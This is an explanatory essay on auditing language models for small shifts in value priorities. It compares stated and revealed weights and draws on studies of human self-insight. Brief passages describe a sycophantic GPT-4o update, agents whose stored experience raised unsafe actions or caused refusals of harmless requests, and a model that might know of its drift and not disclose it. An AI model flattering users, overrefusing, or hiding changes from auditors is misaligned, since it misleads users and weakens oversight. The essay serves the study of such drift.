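# Verbal self-description and small shifts in value priorities

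## What can change in a system's values while its list of values stays the same?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. Their developers then train them further to be honest, to help, and to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers often describe the result as the model's values, which can change later. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, lists some common ways this happens. Providers update models without changing their names, businesses fine-tune them (train them further on a small set of examples) for work such as legal research, and developers increasingly train a model on its own filtered outputs. Below, "value drift" means any change in a system's values after its initial training or release.

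Drift is easy to describe when a system loses a value, as when a model that used to refuse to help with fraud starts helping. But a system can also drift while its list of values stays the same. It may still rank honesty above people's feelings, and say so if asked, yet soften the truth in response to less distress than before. Anyone who audits models by asking them about themselves needs to know whether self-descriptions can reveal this second kind of change and, if not, which questions can.

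### What it means for a model to have values

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a language model can have beliefs or desires. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) uses a definition from Goldstein and Lederman, under which a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which let people describe a model this way without first settling whether it has a mind.

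A simpler definition is enough for measurement. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) define a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a model's response to a subjective question. They judge this from the responses, not from claims about the model's inner nature. Such an influence can be stronger or weaker, which is all the idea of a small shift requires.

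A general self-description names values and perhaps ranks them. A headline value is a value named in such a description, like honesty in "I care about honesty". The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022), whose theory of ten basic human values is now also used in tests of language models, holds that people's values are ordered by importance, but that the trade-off among the values competing in a given case guides action. Similarly, most of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model to behave, concerns factors and priorities for the model to weigh in reaching holistic judgements. A list of headline values doesn't describe how a system weighs them against each other.

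### Asking a model and watching it choose

Economists have long distinguished stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models, separating the principles a model states in response to general prompts from the pattern in its decisions in concrete scenarios. A self-report is any answer in which a system describes its own values, in words or numbers.

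A model's stated ranking of values can differ greatly from the ranking its choices reveal. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) compared the two in GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models gave their stated rankings by answering abstract questions about which of two values matters more, and their revealed rankings came from the actions they chose in about 3,000 dilemmas. *Mind the Gap* (2026) explains that each choice counted as a win for the values supporting the chosen action and a loss for the values supporting the rejected one. The rank correlation between the stated and revealed rankings was -0.115 for GPT-4o and -0.318 for Claude. With only sixteen values to rank, correlations of that size are hard to distinguish from zero, so it is safer to conclude that the stated ranking carried little information about the revealed one than that it was reversed.

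Kaplan rules out using self-report to detect drift because the parameters that may have changed also produce the model's description of itself. That seems too quick, since the same parameters also produce the model's choices, which Kaplan is willing to measure. The usefulness of self-report depends on whether the description changes when the choices do, and on how much the choices have to change first. Models can report at least some of their own states. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* found that the probabilities models state in words measure their beliefs fairly well, especially in more capable models, though this may not be true of values.

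### Weights, thresholds and context-specific priorities

A weight is how much a value or attribute counts when a system compares options. (Engineers also call the numbers inside a neural network its weights; "parameters" avoids the confusion.) The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate, or how much of one value the system gives up for a unit of another. In decision analysis, *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as how much one objective must gain to compensate for a lesser achievement on another. For example, a tenant who wants a low rent and a short commute might have been willing to pay 10 euros a month for each minute saved last year and 14 this year, though she still wants the same two things.

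An order of preference does not determine how much more one thing is valued than another. *Utility Engineering* (2025), which fits numerical scores to the preferences of language models, notes that a set of preferences determines the scores only up to monotonic transformations, so any other numbers in the same order fit equally well. Estimating the size of the differences requires further evidence, such as choices between gambles or between different amounts.

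A threshold is the level of some consideration at which a decision switches. For example, a father used to keep his daughter home from school when her temperature reached 38 degrees, but after a bad winter he does so at 37.5. He may now give her health more weight relative to a missed lesson. Or only the threshold may have changed, because he wants a wider margin of safety but otherwise weighs health against schooling as before.

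A context-specific priority is an ordering or exchange rate that holds in one kind of situation and not in others. For example, a news editor who puts accuracy before speed might, under a new owner, reverse the order only on election nights. A model's priorities could change this way in many contexts. In 308,210 subjective conversations with Claude from one week of February 2025, Huang and colleagues identified 3,307 distinct values, many of them tied to particular tasks. "Healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in answers about controversial events. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) tested four models and found that irrelevant stored facts about a user changed the chain of priorities in their written reasoning. The answer can still sound reasonable and not reveal the change.

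### An assistant with an unwelcome truth

Suppose a user shows an assistant a business plan that the assistant judges will fail. The assistant can say so, or it can praise the good parts and leave the verdict out. Two things are at stake: how much honesty the user would lose by not hearing it, and how much distress the truth would cause, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The assistant tells the truth when

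0.60 × (honesty at stake) > 0.40 × (distress caused).

Dividing through puts the switch at a distress-to-honesty ratio of 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5, so one unit of honesty is worth 1.5 units of distress. If the weights drift to 0.52 and 0.48, the switch moves to 0.52 / 0.48, or about 1.08. Three cases show the effect.

| Honesty at stake | Distress caused | Before drift | After drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 4.80 against 1.60: tells | 4.16 against 1.92: tells |
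| 6 | 8 | 3.60 against 3.20: tells | 3.12 against 3.84: stays silent |
| 3 | 9 | 1.80 against 3.60: stays silent | 1.56 against 4.32: stays silent |

Only the middle case changes, because its ratio of 1.33 lies between the old switching point and the new one. Both versions of the assistant can truthfully say "honesty matters more to me than comfort" without hiding anything.

How many decisions change depends on which cases come up. If both stakes vary evenly and independently from 0 to 10, each case is a point in a square of area 100, with honesty along the bottom and distress up the side. Before the drift, the assistant stays silent in the triangle above the line where distress is 1.5 times honesty. That line meets the top edge at 10 / 1.5 = 6.67, so the triangle's area is ½ × 10 × 6.67 = 33.3. After the drift, the line meets the top edge at 9.23 and the area grows to 46.2. The difference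 is 12.8, so about 13% of decisions change, all from telling to silence, and the share of cases in which the assistant speaks up falls from 67% to 54%.

The sentence about honesty stays true until the weights are equal, at which point the assistant speaks up half the time. From this starting point, drift could change one decision in six before the self-description became false. The 13% figure depends on the range of distress. If distress ran only from 0 to 5, the same drift would change about 6% of decisions.

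The same assistant can illustrate the other kinds of shift. If the weights stay at 0.60 and 0.40 but the assistant speaks only when the honesty side wins by at least half a point, the exchange rate is still 1.5, yet about 8% of decisions change because the threshold has moved. Suppose instead that the only change is for recently bereaved users, for whom the weights become 0.45 and 0.55. About 26% of decisions change in those conversations. If they make up one conversation in twenty, 1.3% of decisions change overall, and "honesty matters more to me than comfort" is still a fair summary of nearly everything the assistant does.

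The rule is a simplification, and staying silent under it does not mean lying. In a passage quoted in *Claude's constitution is an excellent guide for humans too*, Anthropic asks the model to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic", while leaving it some choice over what to emphasise and how to frame it. How the model weighs honesty against comfort can affect that choice.

Reported weights are the ones the assistant gives when asked, such as "70 to 30". Revealed weights are the ones an observer estimates from a series of its choices, 60 to 40 in the example. A forced choice requires the system to pick one of two or more options, with no neutral answer. A graded trade-off is a series of choices in which the amount of one value at stake changes step by step, as when honesty stays at 4 and the distress rises a little each time. The indifference point is where the system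 picks each option equally often, which in the example is a distress of 6 before the drift and 4.33 after it. The resolution of a way of asking is the smallest change in a weight, threshold or priority that it can reliably detect.

### Does real drift look like this?

This would matter little if real models drifted mainly by dropping or reversing values. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest record of how values move during training. It follows four open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families through post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. The model first learns to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then learns from pairs of answers, one of which is labelled "better" (preference optimisation).

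Bhatia and colleagues tested models with 550 questions, fifty on each of eleven contested topics such as immigration and abortion. At intervals during training, each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. The researchers averaged these probabilities and defined the model's value on a topic as the resulting shares of support, opposition and neutrality. Drift magnitude is the change in a share from the start of a training stage to its end. Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before the share comes close to its highest or lowest point. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o's classifications 92% of the time.

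Supervised fine-tuning set most of the profile, and did so early. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, its neutral share on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. When the same model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions, its neutral share changed by only 0.01 and its support rose by 0.15. These shifts matched the data, in which 72% of the sampled WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. People generally use these datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them views on immigration.

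Preference optimisation on standard data had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, which fits their results on abortion, where no share moved by more than 0.13. It fits climate change less well, since support rose by 0.20 under one algorithm, PPO, and by 0.27 under another, SimPO. When the researchers built artificial pairs whose answers took opposite sides, a third algorithm, DPO, raised support on immigration by 0.53, while PPO did not change it. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* later reported a similar pattern, in which Gemini models with supervised fine-tuning alone scored much like the released versions on safety tests. The team cautions against extending the result to other model families.

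So partial shifts do occur, and many are moderate in size, but the shares of supporting, neutral and opposing responses cannot show whether the weights changed. Under PPO on climate change, support rose by 0.20, neutrality fell by 0.18 and opposition hardly moved. The model may have come to give the climate more weight relative to, for example, economic growth. Or it may have kept the same weights and become more willing to take a side, which is a change of threshold. Weights can also change without changing any stance, if none of the questions is close to the point where the stance would switch. Estimating the weights requires a different method, such as the model of polite speech that other researchers have fitted to language models during post-training. The shifts in stance happened before the models were finished, but that matters less than it might seem, since businesses adapt released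 models with the same kind of fine-tuning.

A case much closer to the honesty example happened by accident in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o and the model became noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the relative weighting of reward signals in training shapes a model's behaviour. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, the update's combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The standard pre-launch tests generally looked good, although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout. The account describes a shift in balance, without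 anyone having removed honesty from a list of values. However, the weights it describes belong to the training process, and it takes an inference to get from them to how the model itself trades one value against another.

Some evidence that thresholds can change comes from agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents store lessons from harmless tasks and consult them later, without changing the model's parameters. On one set of harmful browser tasks, the rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In a related test, the researchers replaced the stored lessons with extra instructions of the same length, and GPT-4o's rate barely changed, at 38%. Lessons from refusals had the opposite effect, and also made agents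 refuse harmless requests. A shift in the threshold for refusal would explain both effects well, though a greater priority on finishing the task would explain the rise in unsafe behaviour about as well.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates a related problem, in which the strength of a stored preference drifts as an agent repeatedly summarises its notes. The drift is in the agent's notes, not necessarily in its values.

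Researchers can also shift a single value on purpose. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, fine-tuned three open models to give one of Schwartz's ten values the lowest survey rating while the other nine kept their usual ratings. They then had the models judge everyday conflicts from an online forum. Because they did not expect one value to flip a verdict outright, they measured how far probability moved towards the verdict that a weaker commitment would predict. The average gain on this measure ranged from 5% to 18.5% across the three models, but individual gains were very uneven. For security, the gain was 61% in one model and 11% in another. For conformity, the survey ratings shifted but the judgements did not follow in any of the three models. Because the training was deliberate, the study shows that such a shift can happen, but not how often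 it does.

Existing counts of drift tend to use coarse categories. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) had models play personas through repeated conversations and compared each persona's value position in the first two conversations with its position over the whole history. For GPT-4o, 1.9% of personas drifted by a strict criterion and 0.8% by a lenient one. These figures are reassuring about wholesale changes of position but give little information about movement within a position. Kaplan found that an overall score stayed the same while individual dimensions changed. An assistant whose switching point had fallen from 1.5 to 1.08 would still rank honesty above comfort, so a count of changed rankings would record no drift.

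## How much can a verbal description say about priorities?

An assistant whose priorities have shifted may still describe itself exactly as before. Its wording may be too coarse to reflect the shift, or it may not know that anything has changed. It may also know and not say so, perhaps because its developers trained it to give one approved answer about its values. Better questions and finer scales can fix coarse wording, but they can't give the assistant knowledge it lacks or make it more candid.

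Coarse wording would limit what even a system with perfect self-knowledge and nothing to hide could report, so it makes sense to address wording before asking what systems know. Suppose the assistant that has an unwelcome truth to tell about a business plan knows that its weights for honesty and comfort have moved from 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.52 and 0.48, and will tell anyone who asks. An auditor who asks will learn of the change only if the answer takes a form precise enough to show it.

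### Orderings, labels and ratios

In information theory, picking out one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits. The question "Which matters more to you, honesty or comfort?" has two possible answers, so the reply carries one bit if both are equally likely. Placing the exchange rate between honesty and comfort in one of 20 equally likely bins takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits.

These figures are upper limits, because a predictable answer carries less information. Developers generally want their assistants to put honesty first, and an auditor who is already 95% sure of hearing "honesty" gets only about 0.29 bits, on average, from the reply.

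Verbal labels are more precise than a bare ordering but less precise than a number. The methods in *On Ordinal Information-Based Weighting Methods and Comparison Analyses* include scales that run from "equally important" through "slightly more important" to "much more important". Analysts can convert these labels into ratios, for example 3 for "slightly more important", 5 for "more important" and 7 for "much more important", with the reciprocals for "less important". The table shows the answers a perfectly informed assistant would give before and after the drift.

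| Form of answer | Possible answers | Bits, at most | Before drift | After drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which value comes first | 2 | 1.0 | honesty | honesty |
| Label from "much less" to "much more important" | 7 | 2.8 | equally important | equally important |
| Honesty's share of the weight, in 5-point bins | 20 | 4.3 | 60–65% | 50–55% |
| Honesty's share, as a whole percentage | 101 | 6.7 | 60% | 52% |

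The labels don't show the drift because, of the ratios they stand for, 1 is the closest to both of the assistant's ratios, 1.5 and 1.08. An assistant that used the words more loosely might choose "slightly more important", but it would probably do so both times. Most of the seven labels describe lopsided ratios, and this drift happens near 1.

The order of two values changes only when one overtakes the other, so it would stay the same if honesty's share fell from 95% to 51% but reverse if that share fell from 51% to 49%.

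Longer rankings convey more about priorities. Sixteen values can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways, so a full ranking carries up to 44 bits, and it has many more places where a small shift can cause a swap. If several weights are close together, a slight fall in one will drop it below its neighbour, so a ranking detects small shifts fairly well in the crowded part of the list. It detects them poorly at the top if honesty is weighted well above everything else. A swap in either place doesn't show how far a weight has moved.

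### Why importance depends on the range

An auditor might skip the comparison and ask, "How important is honesty to you, from 0 to 100?" In decision analysis, this question has no definite answer until someone specifies how much honesty is at stake, because a trade-off in Keeney's sense is between amounts. This is so even though a rating looks more precise than an ordering.

A woman choosing between jobs would give up $500 of salary for each extra day of holiday. Her offers range from $25,000 to $35,000 in salary and from 5 to 25 days of holiday. The salary range is $10,000, and the holiday range is worth 20 × $500, also $10,000, to her, so she can truthfully call salary and holiday equally important. If the offers had the same salary range but only 10 to 20 days of holiday, the holiday range would be worth $5,000 and salary would be twice as important as holiday, even though she would still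 give up $500 for each extra day.

The same answer can also imply different exchange rates. If she said salary and holiday were equally important in both cases, an analyst who believed her would infer that she values a day of holiday at $500 when the range of holidays is wide and at $1,000 when it is narrow.

People do answer this way. Fischer (1995) asked people to weigh these same ranges of salary and holiday in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*. According to Baron's *Measuring value tradeoffs* (2000), respondents who simply assigned weights gave holiday no more importance, relative to salary, when its range was 20 days than when it was 10. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) tested two methods in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* and found that people adjusted their weights too little for the range with both.

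*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collects results on an index that equals 1 when people adjust their weights fully to the range and 0 when they don't adjust them at all. Von Nitzsch and Weber's subjects averaged 0.34. Fischer's subjects scored 0.12 when they stated importance directly and between 0.63 and 0.78 when they made explicit trade-offs.

Ignoring the range can lead to silly choices. Monat describes a buyer who gives price 70% of the weight and compares cars costing $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If an analyst stretches that $200 difference over a scale from 0 to 10 and keeps the 70% weight, the cheapest car ranks first, even though the most expensive one is better on fuel economy, performance and style. Adjusting for the range cuts the weight on price to about 18%, and the most expensive car then ranks first by a wide margin.

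The British government manual *Multi-criteria analysis* gives the everyday example of a family choosing among seven toasters. Fred cares most about evenness of toasting, but his daughter Caroline points out that every toaster on the shortlist is above average for evenness. The family therefore gives evenness 15 points out of 100 and price 30. Fred described his values accurately, but his description didn't establish how much evenness should count in this choice. Newer British guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, recommends "swing weighting", which takes account of both a criterion's importance and the gap between the best and worst options on it.

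People who ignore the range may be answering a different question, about how much they care in general, rather than making a mistake. Stewart and Ely, whose 1984 study Monat quotes, suspected that such weights represented "general values or attitudes toward the criteria". Monat argues that people don't naturally think in terms of the options in front of them, and recommends scales whose end points come from a person's wider experience. If a model's importance ratings also reflected a broad range, an auditor could compare them over time without knowing the range, provided it stayed the same, which nobody could be sure of after an update.

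A change of range could make the assistant's drift look like a shift in the opposite direction. Its answer of 60 to 40 applies when honesty and distress both range from 0 to 10. Suppose an auditor asks again after the drift, but about conversations in which distress only goes up to 5. The correct answer is now 5.2 to 2.4, or 68 to 32, so honesty appears to have gained weight even though it has lost some.

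Specifying amounts removes this ambiguity, though people often give the amounts too little weight. Baron describes a study by Jones-Lee, Loomes and Philips in which people stated what they would pay for car safety devices. They offered only about 20% more to cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000. Taken literally, their answers mean that they valued each unit of risk reduction much less when the total reduction was larger.

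### How often is "usually"?

Instead of rating its values, the assistant could describe its behaviour by saying, "I usually tell users the truth, even when it hurts." In the example, it does this in 67% of cases before the drift and 54% after, so "usually" is defensible both times.

Words for amount or frequency don't stand for fixed quantities. *The choice of response alternatives in COVID-19 social science surveys* illustrates this with a scene from the film *Annie Hall*, in which two partners have sex three times a week, which Alvie calls "hardly ever" and Annie calls "constantly". When Wright and colleagues asked British people how much television they watched, those from social classes that watched more reported more hours for the same verbal answer.

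Peasgood, Chang and colleagues (2021) asked 1,377 adults in the UK to place common survey phrases on a slider from 0 to 100 (*The role of response domain and scale label in the quantitative interpretation*). On average, people put "slight difficulty" at 27 and "some difficulty" at 50. But the standard deviations were 16 and 17 points, so one person often put "slight difficulty" about where another put "some difficulty".

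The meaning of "sometimes" also varied by topic. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, people put it 13 points higher for feeling happy than for feeling lonely, a gap as large as the fall in how often the assistant tells the truth. This may be due more to negative phrasing than to loneliness itself, since the study had only one negative item. Either way, it makes priorities harder to compare across contexts. If an assistant is described as "sometimes" softening the truth for both founders and the bereaved, the matching words are weak evidence of matching behaviour.

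An auditor who compares a system with its own earlier version has an easier task than one who compares two people, because an unusual interpretation of a word does little harm if it stays the same. Reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* suggest that individuals interpret probability words fairly consistently, even though one person takes "likely" to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%. Other studies dispute this consistency, and the format of the question can greatly affect the answers. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 54% of users took "likely" to mean 50% or less when they answered in frequencies, but only 16% to 18% did when they answered in percentages or degrees of certainty.

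Opposite phrases aren't always symmetric, either. *Quantifying the qualities of language* describes a group of raters who put "quite likely" at 0.79 on average and "quite unlikely" at 0.11, not the 0.21 that symmetry would require. So "honesty matters quite a bit more than comfort" and "comfort matters quite a bit less than honesty" may not convey the same ratio, and an auditor should keep the wording fixed.

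In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) measured how finely 19 language models use words for probability. They gave each model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word or short phrase to describe that probability. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. The gap between the two numbers reflects both how few distinct levels the model's phrases convey and how inconsistently the model uses them. For comparison, always answering 50 would produce an average error of 25 points.

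GPT-5.5 did best, with an average error of 4.5 points. It returned 15 distinct numbers over 150 trials. A model that used 15 levels with perfect consistency would have had an error of 1.7, so most of GPT-5.5's error came from inconsistency. Claude Opus 4.5 also returned 15 distinct numbers, with an error of 6.6. Four smaller models did worse than always answering 50.

If models described weights in words about as well as they describe probabilities, the best models' descriptions might barely reflect a fall in honesty's share from 60 to 52. For nine of the nineteen models, the average error in describing probabilities was larger than that eight-point shift. Models would probably describe values less accurately than probabilities, because English has many phrases for probability, on a scale whose ends everyone understands, and a phrase like "matters a lot to me" has no such scale.

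### What a complete description would cost

A verbal description of a system's priorities can still be as precise as anyone likes, because language includes numerals, conditions and tables. The assistant's whole decision rule fits in one line of arithmetic. One more clause could add a context-specific priority, such as giving honesty 45% of the weight when the user is recently bereaved. Whether the numbers in a model's description are accurate is a separate question.

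Priorities are difficult to describe fully in words because there is so much to state. With sixteen values, a system can choose one as the unit and state the worth of the other fifteen relative to it. If the system is perfectly consistent, those fifteen ratios determine the ratios for all 120 pairs. For example, if honesty is worth 1.5 times as much as comfort, and comfort twice as much as privacy, then honesty is worth three times as much as privacy. But the ratios may differ from one kind of situation to another. If they differ in each of fifty contexts, a full description needs 50 × 15 = 750 independent ratios. An inconsistent system could need up to 6,000, one for every pair in every context.

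An exact description would take 750 numbers, which is a lot for a person to report but not for a language model. At 4.3 bits each, they come to about 3,200 bits, as much storage as 400 letters of plain text. Printed as a table, they would fill a page or two. The length of an exact description is therefore a weaker objection than it first appears.

Setting up the table is harder. Someone has to define a unit for each value, and it isn't clear what a unit of honesty would be outside a worked example. Someone also has to choose the contexts. Ten yes-or-no features of a conversation, such as whether the user is bereaved or has asked for blunt feedback, produce 1,024 combinations and 15,360 ratios. These ratios also assume a constant exchange rate within each context. If the first unit of distress matters less than the tenth, a single ratio can't describe the trade-off.

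A system with orderly priorities could be described with much less, using one general set of ratios and a list of exceptions. Some researchers describe people with a general profile alone. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses profiles of 19 numbers, one for each value in a version of Schwartz's theory. Participants rated how similar they were to the people in 57 short portraits. The researchers averaged the ratings for each value and scaled them relative to the participant's other values. These profiles are compact, but they don't distinguish between contexts or specify how much of one value a person would give up for another. Evidence from Claude's conversations suggests that a model's priorities might vary by task. If they do, most of the interesting drift could happen in the exceptions to its general ratios.

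Reporting a change takes far less information than describing everything. Picking out one of 750 ratios takes about 9.6 bits, and giving its new bin takes another 4.3. A single sentence can do both, such as "With recently bereaved users, I now give honesty 45% of the weight instead of 60%." But the system has to be able to report its old weights as well as its new ones, or the auditor has to have kept the old table.

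Verbal descriptions without numbers can work quite well for some purposes. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read some of a person's ratings, such as whether chatbot replies were toxic, and write a short description of the person's values. A second model used the description to predict that person's other ratings. On the study's four large datasets, the descriptions kept more than 70% of the predictive information that the second model could extract from the original ratings.

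But much of that information was coarse. The researchers also sorted people into just two groups and gave each group a single shared description. This kept 60% of the information on the toxicity ratings and 51% on a survey of American opinions. Eight groups did about as well as a separate description for every person. Knowing a person's group provides at most one bit of information when there are two groups, and at most three bits when there are eight. Coarse descriptions work here because people differ a lot from each other. An assistant that drifts from 60 to 52 differs only a little from its earlier self, so it would probably stay in the same group.

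Most of the obstacles, then, come from short, general answers. An auditor can use plain language to ask for a ratio instead of an ordering, fix the range and name the situation. Language itself imposes narrower limits. Words of degree have no fixed size, and although numerals can solve that problem, they can't help when a situation has no name. For example, the assistant might soften its verdicts for users who write long, apologetic messages, but these users don't fit a category like "bereaved" that it or the auditor would think to mention. Showing the choices themselves may be the easiest way to convey such a priority. In the comparison by Sorensen and colleagues, examples of people's ratings generally predicted their other ratings better than the descriptions did.

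## How accurately do people report the weights behind their own choices?

A precise question only helps if the person answering it knows the answer. Psychologists have studied whether people know their own weights for more than fifty years by comparing the weights people report with the weights inferred from their choices. Some found very little self-knowledge and others found a surprising amount, partly because they measured it differently.

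### The case against self-knowledge

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When asked why they did something, people name a cause that seems plausible, and they are right when the real cause happens to be plausible.

In the best-known demonstration, 52 passers-by compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

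The shoppers' denials may have been more accurate than they look. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, point out that shoppers may have looked from left to right and switched whenever the next pair was at least as good. They would then have ended up on the right without caring about position. The shoppers didn't report that rule either, but a commentary on the article notes that they had no good reason to prefer any pair, so any reason they gave would be wrong. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that introspection is about the decision process itself, while sceptics tested whether people know what caused that process.

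Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that people might sometimes report such processes accurately. Their experiment with identical stockings is a poor guide to how well an assistant could report on weighing honesty against comfort, because the assistant has two real considerations to weigh.

### Stated weights and fitted weights

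Policy capturing is a more relevant test. As *Information acquisition and cognitive processes during strategic decision-making* describes it, people judge a series of simulated cases that differ on several attributes, and a regression estimates how much each attribute influenced their judgements. For example, a doctor might say how likely she would be to prescribe a drug to each of fifty imaginary patients. The researcher can then compare the estimated weights with the weights the doctor reports.

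Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed this literature in 1971 and concluded that people overestimate the importance of minor attributes and underestimate how much they rely on a few major ones. This kind of error would also make changes in the weights look smaller than they are. If someone's reported weights were always half as far from an even split as the real ones, a shift from 60 to 52 percent would be reported as a shift from 55 to 51 percent.

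People who can't state their weights well may still recognise them. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, found that people could often pick out their own fitted weights from a set that included other people's. This suggests that some of the difficulty comes from producing the numbers. An auditor could similarly show a system several sets of weights and ask which is its own, but the sets would have to differ by less than the drift the auditor hopes to detect.

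Recognition tests don't settle what people know about their own weights, however. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from among their colleagues'. They were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than the ones researchers had fitted to their decisions. In a second study, 30 doctors chose which information to look at before deciding. Their ratings of its influence resembled what they looked at, but not what affected their decisions. The doctors may have known what they paid attention to and mistaken that for what they relied on. An assistant with the same kind of self-knowledge might report no change in how much the user's feelings count because it considers them just as often after a drift as before.

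A mismatch between stated and fitted weights can also come from the fitting. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, argues that researchers try to recover the same process twice, from the person's judgements and from their description, and that either attempt can fail. The weights can depend on how people are asked too, since people can weigh attributes differently when they choose between options than when they name an amount that would make two options equal.

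### A hundred choices between homes

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tried to fix one of these problems. Earlier researchers had generally assumed that everyone multiplies each attribute by its weight and adds up the results. Many people use shortcuts instead, and a model that ignores the shortcuts may estimate their weights incorrectly.

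Participants made 100 choices, each between two options described on nine attributes. In two studies the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the third they were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer for one of the films they had chosen. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not tell them they would have to report it.

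Participants then rated how much they had cared about each attribute on a 100-point scale, where the lowest rating meant that it hadn't mattered to them and the highest that it alone had decided their choices. They also ticked the attributes they had used and named the one they had used most, so that people who had taken a shortcut could describe it properly.

The researchers fitted six models to each person's choices. One was the full weighted sum, and the others combined three shortcuts: basing the choice on a single attribute, weighting all the considered attributes equally, and noting only which option was better on each attribute, not by how much. Only 40% of participants used the full weighted sum. When the researchers tested the procedure on simulated participants, the fitted weights matched the true ones almost perfectly.

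For each participant, they then calculated the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine fitted ones.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Average correlation without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
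| Average gap between reported and fitted weight, on a scale from −1 to 1 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

People who used a single attribute could get a perfect correlation just by naming it. They made up about half of the participants in the studies of homes and 15% in the study of films, but leaving them out lowered the averages only slightly. The correlations were much higher than specialists expected. Morris and colleagues described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists, whose average prediction was a correlation of 0.44. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by three of them.

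Participants might have worked out their weights by remembering their choices, as an observer could. To test this, the researchers paired new participants with people from the first home study and the film study. These observers saw every choice their partner had made, then estimated their partner's weights. They were paid a bonus for accuracy, which the original participants were not. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, lower than their partners' by 0.17 and 0.25.

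People seem to know something about their weights that observers can't learn from their choices. Morris and colleagues think introspection is the likely source but don't claim to have proved it, since people might also draw on memories or private theories about themselves. There is some evidence against these alternatives, because participants with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers who were demographically similar to their partners did no better than other observers. The observers' scores also show that much of the accuracy doesn't require introspection. This matters for interpreting results from language models, which other researchers have since given a similar task.

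Participants were worse at reporting how they had turned their weights into choices. Between 35% and 47% identified the best-fitting combination of shortcuts, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. A threshold is also part of how weights become choices, so accurate reports of weights are weak evidence that a system could report a change in its threshold.

Accuracy also ranged from near-perfect to worse than chance, and none of the researchers' measures of individual differences reliably predicted it, including questionnaires about how introspective people considered themselves.

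### Parents choosing schools

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) reached a gloomier conclusion in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*. In one of their studies, 202 parents of high-school-aged children made 14 choices, each among three imaginary schools described on seven attributes, including graduation rate and average test score. The parents then rated each attribute's importance from 1 to 9 and stated what percentage of their decisions had depended on it.

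To find the revealed weights, the researchers estimated how much each parent valued each of the five possible levels of an attribute. An attribute's weight was the gap in value between its best and worst levels, divided by the total of the gaps for all seven attributes. If going from the worst graduation rate to the best added 3 units of value, and the seven gaps totaled 12 units, graduation rate would have a weight of 25%. These weights depend on each attribute's range, which people tend to neglect when they state weights, and this may explain some of the mismatch.

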